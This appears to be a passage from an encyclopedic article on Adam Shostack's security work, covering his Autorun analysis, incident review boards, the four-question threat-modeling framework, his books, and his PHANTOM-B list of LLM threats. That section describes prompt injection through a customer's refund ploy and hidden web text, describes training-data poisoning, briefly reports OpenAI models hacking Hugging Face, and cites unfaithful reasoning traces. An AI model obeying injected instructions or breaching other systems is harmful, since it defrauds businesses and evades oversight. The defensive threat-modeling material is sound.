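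By this count, USB drives accounted for 26 percent of infections in the first half of 2011 and network drives for 17 percent. Vulnerabilities accounted for about 6 percent, and none of the 27 families was known to use one that the software's maker hadn't yet fixed. The equal division is a guess, and if Conficker spread mainly through the vulnerability, it exaggerates Autorun's share. These figures cover months after the update, so the decision must have relied on earlier figures.

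Infections then fell sharply. The table combines figures from Faulhaber and colleagues, from Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011), and from Microsoft data in The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011).

| Autorun-abusing malware in May 2011 | Compared with | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per scanned Windows XP computer | 2010 | 59% |
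| Infections per scanned Windows Vista computer | 2010 | 74% |
| Detections on supported versions of XP and Vista | January 2011 | 62–82% |
| All infections, a little over 400,000 | June 2010 peak of about 1.8 million | More than three quarters |

The update was probably the main cause, since The Register reported that the drop began almost immediately. But the June 2010 peak came eight months before the update, and infections may already have been declining. Antivirus programs were removing the same malware, and criminals may have been moving to other methods. The rates per computer rule out the simplest alternative, that people were just replacing old computers with new ones running Windows 7. Comparing XP computers with and without the update would be a better test. Shostack warned that nobody knew how many infections Autorun caused, because most of this malware could also spread in other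 ways.

He also explained that Microsoft didn't call the change a security update because Autorun worked as its designers intended and therefore wasn't a vulnerability. Anyone counting only vulnerabilities would have missed one of the main ways malware spread.

### Near misses and crash investigations

Breach notices record defenses that failed, but people also need to know which ones succeed. *That Was Close!* (2018), by Jonathan Bair, Steven Bellovin, Shostack and two others, proposes collecting reports of near misses, as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does for flying. Suppose someone steals an administrator's password from the online shop, but a second login check stops the thief. If many companies reported such events, researchers could see which defenses were stopping attacks.

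Companies may fear that a report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Bair and his co-authors propose voluntary reporting to a neutral party, perhaps with a reward. This might persuade some companies, but voluntary reports can't show how common near misses are, because nobody knows how many companies kept quiet.

For serious failures, Shostack looked to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes and publishes its findings. He and Rob Knake had spent several years working on adapting aviation's methods to cybersecurity when Harvard's Belfer Center held an online workshop in spring 2021. More than 70 experts, including leaders from the NTSB, took part over four months. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) reports the results, but doesn't present them as a consensus of the participants.

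Knake and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison has limits. A cyber incident usually leaves no crash site, so a board must first find out that something has happened. They also advised investigators to look for contributing factors instead of a single root cause, because complex systems rarely fail for only one reason. Ebert and colleagues (2023) add in *Learning from safety science* that investigators tend to find what they look for. An engineer may blame a technical fault and a sociologist the company's culture, and they will recommend different remedies.

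President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, while Knake, Shostack and Wheeler were still preparing their report. Shostack welcomed the board. He, Bellovin and Wheeler published ten questions for it in February 2022, the month its first members joined. By May 2023 he thought the board had "fallen away" from its mission of writing the definitive history of major incidents, and he proposed three past incidents for it to investigate.

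The board completed three reviews, and the last blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese group's access to senior officials' email. It had no power to demand evidence and could review only what the president or one of two officials assigned to it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, ending an investigation into Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. A department memo cited "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, later asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone revived it, because it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

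The board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, the country's air traffic system, a major bank and the National Security Agency all had failures within six days. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that no federal agency had published an account examining them together. Senator Mark Warner suspected a rush to patch flaws that AI was exposing. In 2002, Shostack and his co-authors had studied the risk of patching early. In its own report, Microsoft blamed a defect from a July fix, a surge of traffic and nearly 14 percent of capacity being offline.

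Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create an independent board with subpoena power, whose investigations would include AI-driven attacks. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board on cyber and AI incidents. Its name suggests the approach that Knake and colleagues had advised against. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

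### Cyber public health

Since 2022, Shostack has written several reports on what security could learn from crash investigators, who study one accident at a time, and public health officials, who also count cases across a whole population. One report covers vital statistics, the basic counts that public health depends on, and the difficulty of producing them for computers. The Autorun figures show why these counts matter. Microsoft could calculate infections per scanned computer because it knew how many computers it had scanned, but breach notices don't include a comparable total.

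Health research also offers ideas about why people ignore good advice. For *A Cyber Belief Model* (2023), Shostack adapted a model of health behavior and used nine interviews to examine how organizations responded to a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software. They generally knew about the flaw and had been prompted to act, but other barriers remained. The interviews suggest that making the fix easier may help more than issuing more warnings, though nine interviews are too few to establish this.

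*Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System* (2025), by Shostack, Jean Camp and four others, calls for national institutions to collect security data and measure outcomes. *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* (2025), by Josiah Dykstra and Shostack, draws six lessons from COVID-19 and recommends agreeing on roles before a crisis. Dykstra and Shostack acknowledge the limits of the pandemic metaphor. Germs can evolve, but they can't deliberately choose new targets based on what defenders publish, as human attackers can.

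Attackers can adapt, so last year's figures may be a poor guide to next year's attacks. Shostack accepts that attacks keep improving, and argued in a 2018 talk that threat modeling must change with them. In the Autorun case, he knew that attackers might switch to CDs, but expected this to matter less because people burn CDs less often than they plug in USB drives. By June 2011 criminals had shown little interest in CDs. But in December 2012, *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) reported that Autorun malware was back, which is a good reason to keep collecting data after a fix appears to have worked.

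## Independent work: the four questions, the books, teaching and AI systems

Shostack founded Shostack + Associates in 2016. The company sells training, consulting and talks, mostly on threat modeling. In August 2026 it ran its first four-day course at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Students draw data flow diagrams, look for threats, argue about what to fix, then learn when to use LLMs for the same work. Yun (2026), an engineer at the company, reports in *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* that everyone in these classes is at least a little confused about LLMs, including people who use them daily.

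Shostack is also an affiliate professor at the University of Washington, and the university's page *Adam Shostack* lists the security engineering seminars he taught there in autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. He sits on Black Hat's review board, which, according to SiliconANGLE, checks every research submission for authenticity and relevance. A Black Hat press release, apparently from 2011, names him as a member of the first review board. He is one of five leaders of the threat modeling project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. The project collects techniques from many methods and groups them by four questions that Shostack wrote.

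### Four questions and their wording

Shostack calls these questions the Four Question Framework:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The four questions follow the order of the four steps he taught at Microsoft, but they don't prescribe a technique. A team can answer the first question with a whiteboard sketch and the second with STRIDE or the card game. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates the work on the questions to 2006–2014 and explains why people shouldn't casually rephrase them. He had changed them himself, since the first question in his 2014 textbook was "What are you building?"

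"Working on" limits the job to whatever is changing now, which is also the easiest part to change further, whereas "building" suggests that a team must analyze everything it has ever built. If the online shop's developers are adding gift cards this week, they look at gift cards. Shostack also replaced "you" with "we" because "you" made the questioner sound like a visiting consultant. He wants each team to look at the system from its own position, so the people who write the mobile app consider threats to the app. He admits that teams may then miss threats that arise from how the parts combine, but thinks that wider views produce fewer findings anyone can act on.

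"What can go wrong?" requires no security vocabulary, so an executive can answer it, and nobody has to argue about the definition of a threat. The third question is what the team will "do", because fixing the problem is only one option. A team might decide not to collect photographs of customers' identity cards, because protecting them would cost more than they are worth. The future tense makes the repairs part of ordinary development, so threat modeling doesn't get blamed for the time they take. This is partly a change in how the time is counted, since the repairs take just as long either way.

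The fourth question began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram and some threats. Shostack now also asks participants whether they would do it again and whether they would recommend it to colleagues. Their answers help predict whether the practice will last in a company, but they are a poor guide to how many threats a team missed, as the confident students in Leuven showed.

In 2020 Shostack and 14 others wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of values such as "people and collaboration over processes, methodologies, and tools". Its section *What is threat modeling?* uses the same four questions, except that the last one asks whether the team did a good *enough* job. In *Shostack's Four Question Frame for Threat Modeling*, he writes that he appreciates the reduced pressure but misses the aspiration. He also lists Google, Amazon's cloud business and the US Medicare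 agency as users of the questions. The energy company Equinor tells its developers in *Getting Started* that all threat modeling revolves around the four questions. Their popularity doesn't show that teams who use them build safer products.

### Who "we" leaves out

Shostack later found a problem with the word "we" in the four questions. He had written them for people who build a system and can change it, but many people have to live with systems they had no part in building, such as traffic cameras or software that screens job applications. *Who Are "We"?* (Shostack, 2025) calls the builders creators and the outsiders analysts. Creators can read the source code and talk to whoever makes the decisions, while analysts have to work from what they can observe.

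His main example is a smart lock, which Julia Slupska and Leonie Tanczer had tried to threat model for cases of domestic abuse. The usual methods assume a trustworthy administrator. Suppose Alice lives with Bob, who is abusive. If Bob administers the lock, it may notify him when Alice resets it, or prompt him to approve the change. If Alice administers it, Bob may know her password or demand access, and the lock may notify him if she limits his access. The manufacturer probably imagines one administrator who sets the rules and some users who open the door. It may dismiss two people sharing the administrator's password as an edge case. STRIDE won't help Alice work out the danger for herself.

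For people in Alice's position, Shostack proposes four other questions: What have they delivered? How will it hurt me? Can I protect myself? Should I even use it? Someone with little technical skill could start by checking whether the product works without an account or an internet connection. He says these questions need testing with users. The last question assumes that people can choose whether to use a product, but often they can't, as with the traffic cameras and hiring software in his own examples.

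Shostack regrets "implying that threat modeling techniques are universal". He traces the problem to Microsoft, which put technical participants and technical threats first and seldom discussed the people its products affected. Some researchers now begin with the people affected. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026) describes threat modeling with young Chinese women who live alone. It covers smart home devices, but also social norms and the obstacles to getting help.

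### A textbook and a Star Wars book

*Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014) has more than 600 pages, organized around the four questions. The opening part includes diagrams, which help answer "What are you building?" The second, "Finding Threats," covers what can go wrong, using STRIDE, attack trees (which break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it), libraries of known attacks and tools for privacy. The next part covers defenses and trade-offs, and includes a chapter on checking that the team has addressed the threats. The rest covers difficult areas such as cryptography, and how to introduce threat modeling to a company.

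Reviewers liked the book, and Rothke gave it ten out of ten. Schneier (2014), in *Adam Shostack's Threat Modeling*, called it "probably the best IT security book of the year", though he had written papers with Shostack. The privacy lawyer Michael Whitener was at first inclined to avoid it, but thought that readers who had never written code would finish it with an excellent understanding of the subject. Richard Austin recommended it but warned that experienced professionals might find it slow. He had also tried the card game with students, who found many more threats than they had with checklists, though he stressed that this wasn't a scientific study. The least enthusiastic review, an unsigned one in *Book Reviews*, was still positive, but the reviewer thought some middle chapters drifted into theory and couldn't always tell whether the book was for developers or for people hoping to become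 specialists.

*Threats: What Every Engineer Should Learn from Star Wars* (2023) is about half as long and has a wider audience, including engineers with no security background. Six of its nine chapters each cover one STRIDE threat, in order, though Shostack renames the last one "expansion of authority". The others cover randomness, how programs misread input, and kill chains, which describe an attack as a series of stages.

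The book starts with R2-D2, a robot carrying a recorded message from Princess Leia. Tanium's *Best New (Cyber) Read*, an interview with Shostack, gives the opening puzzle, which is how R2-D2 decides to show the recording to Obi-Wan Kenobi but not to Luke Skywalker. The answer is authentication, which means checking that people are who they claim to be. If the robot played the message to anyone who gave the right name, an enemy soldier could give that name. The matching threat is spoofing. Luke does it when he puts on a stormtrooper's armor, and Leia notices that he is too short. Armor is poor proof of identity because anybody who steals a suit can wear it. The online shop has the same problem when somebody asks to reset a password, because a code that a stranger can guess is also poor proof of identity.

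Dietrich (2023), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E174*, found the book light and entertaining for both beginners and experts, despite preferring Star Trek. Rothke also recommended it, but thought many of the analogies might not work for people who don't know the films.

### A model that still remembered Harry Potter

In March 2024 Shostack published an LLM experiment that tested two Microsoft researchers' answer to the fourth question. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had described a way to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, and wrote that they could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content".

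For *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) downloaded their model to a 2019 iMac and tried ten prompts. Two of the answers named Harry Potter. One of these explained that a "muggle" is a non-magical person in "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett", which names the wrong author. Two more answers came close, including one about a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". An extra prompt about a man whose life was difficult because his name was Harry Potter produced the clearest answer, which named J.K. Rowling.

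This was a small, informal test. Shostack didn't run the same prompts on the original model, so he couldn't say how much the training had removed. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that some of the knowledge remained. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) supports him with a different technique, showing that asking in Russian could get Harry Potter facts out of a model trained to forget them.

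Shostack hadn't read all of Eldan and Russinovich's paper before he started. He thinks this helped, because otherwise he would have assumed that they had dealt with "muggle" and he wouldn't have tried it.

### PHANTOM-B

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) lists eight threats to systems that use an LLM, and the list is meant to be as easy to remember as STRIDE. Shostack thanks ChatGPT for the acrostic that gives the list its name. The list is for companies that call an LLM from their own products, and it leaves out threats that matter only to those training one.

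Suppose the online shop adds a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds, using another company's LLM.

The team answers *What are we working on?* by drawing a diagram of the customer, the web server, the LLM, the order database and the refund system, and marking the boundaries between the shop, its customers and the LLM's provider. PHANTOM-B covers the LLM and the part of the shop's software that communicates with it. STRIDE still applies to the whole diagram.

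*What can go wrong?* The team considers each letter in turn:

- P is for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text works as an instruction. A customer might write that her grandmother always refunded loyal customers without asking questions. The text can also be indirect, hidden in a web page or document that the LLM reads. Shostack considers the problem currently unsolvable, because an LLM processes instructions and other input together.
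- H is for hallucination, output that conflicts with facts, math or common sense. The chatbot might promise a 90-day return period that the shop doesn't offer.
- A is for anthropomorphization, or treating the LLM as a person. The developers might write "do not give improper refunds" and expect it to feel bound by this.
- N is for non-explainability. A customer who doesn't get a refund may want to know why, and the LLM's own account of its decision may be a plausible story.
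- T is for training issues. The model may have learned from bad data, either by accident or because somebody planted it. Shostack cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough, across a wide range of model sizes. The shop can't change the training data, but it can choose another model.
- O is for over-reliance, which means accepting the output because checking it takes effort. The shop might let the chatbot approve refunds of any size with nobody looking.
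- M is for missing security engineering. In the rush to launch, the team might let the chatbot open any order whose number a customer types in.
- B is for biases. The chatbot might be more suspicious of customers with certain names, which could be illegal as well as unfair.

*What are we going to do about it?* Shostack leaves defenses out of PHANTOM-B because he thinks others cover them well and they change faster than the threats do. The shop could use ordinary code, outside the LLM, to restrict the chatbot to the logged-in customer's own orders and send every refund over $20 to an employee. Each successful prompt injection would then cost the shop at most $20. The shop also needs a daily limit because, as Shostack warned in his 1996 guidelines, attackers can automate a small scam.

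*Did we do a good job?* The team checks that it considered all eight threats, tries some of the attacks on the finished chatbot, and later compares its list with customers' complaints.

Some of Shostack's explanations are stronger than his evidence. In the white paper, he only wonders whether telling an LLM not to do something makes it more likely to do it. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of his Black Hat talk, states that such instructions "tend to backfire", but neither text cites a measurement. In the white paper, he also calls LLMs "shockingly bad at math", which was no longer true of the best models by July 2026.

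*Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) gives a more substantial example of over-reliance. A Dutch government system led to accusations of tax fraud against 26,000 families, and the government resigned. Civil servants had reviewed every case the system flagged. The scandal predates today's chatbots, but the shop runs a similar risk because its employee might approve every large refund without much thought.

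Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of PHANTOM-B. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says that his company "validated" it alongside large cloud providers and banks, and that a team can apply it in under an hour, but he gives no results. In his own comparison with six alternatives, such as OWASP's top ten list for LLMs, he rated PHANTOM-B easy to learn and use but low in detail. PHANTOM-B is free to use, but he has a commercial interest in it, since his announcement advertises a paid course. Black Hat gave him a slot to present it, but he and his chief operating officer, Kymberlee Price, sit on the conference's review board, so the slot is weak evidence of outside approval.

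### Can AI do the threat modeling?

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, a member of OWASP's online forum asked it for a table of spoofing threats to a cloud system and said the answer saved hours of work. In *Threat Modeling in the Age of OpenAI's Chatbot*, Shostack (2022) thought such tools might transform threat modeling, partly by giving beginners something to start from. He worried that "mostly good enough" answers would lead people to stop paying attention. He asked ChatGPT the same question and got very different threats. In *More on GPT-3 and threat modeling*, he adds that a team that leaves the job to a chatbot loses the conversation among its members, and perhaps the feeling of ownership that makes people see the fixes through.

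Shostack has stayed skeptical of using LLMs for threat modeling but hasn't ruled it out. Shostack + Associates' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* concedes that an LLM may do better than untrained people, or than no threat modeling at all. Shostack expects better results from carefully built and tested products than from plain chatbots. He praises one such product from IriusRisk and discloses that he is on the company's advisory board.

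In May 2026, in *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, Shostack criticized an AI-written threat model for some insecure sample code. The threat model began with lists of assets and likely attackers, and the asset list mixed up targets, methods of attack and consequences. He thought it was just credible enough to convince a non-expert, and concluded that developers must know enough about threat modeling to find such an answer odd. The threat model was a single answer to a general prompt, and it did identify several serious vulnerabilities in the code.

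Some of his 2022 forecasts have come true early. In *25 Years in Application Security*, published that January, he predicted that tools would replace "artisanal" coding and analysis within 25 years. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reported that Mozilla had used the AI model Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, though only three warranted CVE entries. Shostack's roundup for November 2026 links to articles on how AI-discovered bugs are straining Microsoft and how the travel company TUI uses AI to support threat modeling by more than 100 teams.

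He was also right that attackers would be able to exploit systems that learn from "real-world data". His December 2022 view that chatbots parrot threats somebody has already written about now looks too dismissive, at least for code. The flaws in Firefox may have been of familiar kinds, but finding them took more than repeating a list. He had forecast that machine learning systems would be explainable. LLMs readily produce explanations, but in October 2026 he pointed to research by the AI company Anthropic showing that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't accurately record how it reached its answer.

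### The second edition

Shostack's publisher plans to release *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security in an AI World*, the second edition of his textbook, on 2 February 2027. In his August 2026 announcement, Shostack says that roughly half of the book is new or substantially rewritten. According to Shostack + Associates' *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling*, three of the five parts now take their titles from the four questions, and two new chapters cover LLMs, one on threats and the other on models and defenses.

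The rebuilt part on defenses has chapters on technical measures, managing the work as a project, handling the risk that remains, and whether the team did a good job. A longer chapter on diagrams came about after someone at a large bank asked how to draw one. Shostack realized the person wanted to know which kind of diagram to draw, and why.

He has also shortened "trust boundary" to "boundary". *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* (Shostack, 2026) explains that some students got stuck on what "trust" meant, while most developers already understand boundaries. People use "boundary" to mean a place in the system, the policy that should apply there, or the mechanism that enforces it. In the shop's chatbot, these would be the connection between the LLM and the refund system, the $20 limit, and the code that checks it. In 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform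 for sharing AI models, and Shostack attributes this partly to a failure to make boundaries work.

To make room, about six chapters and three or four appendices from the first edition will move to the book's website, including those on attack trees, threat modeling tools and the cards from his game.
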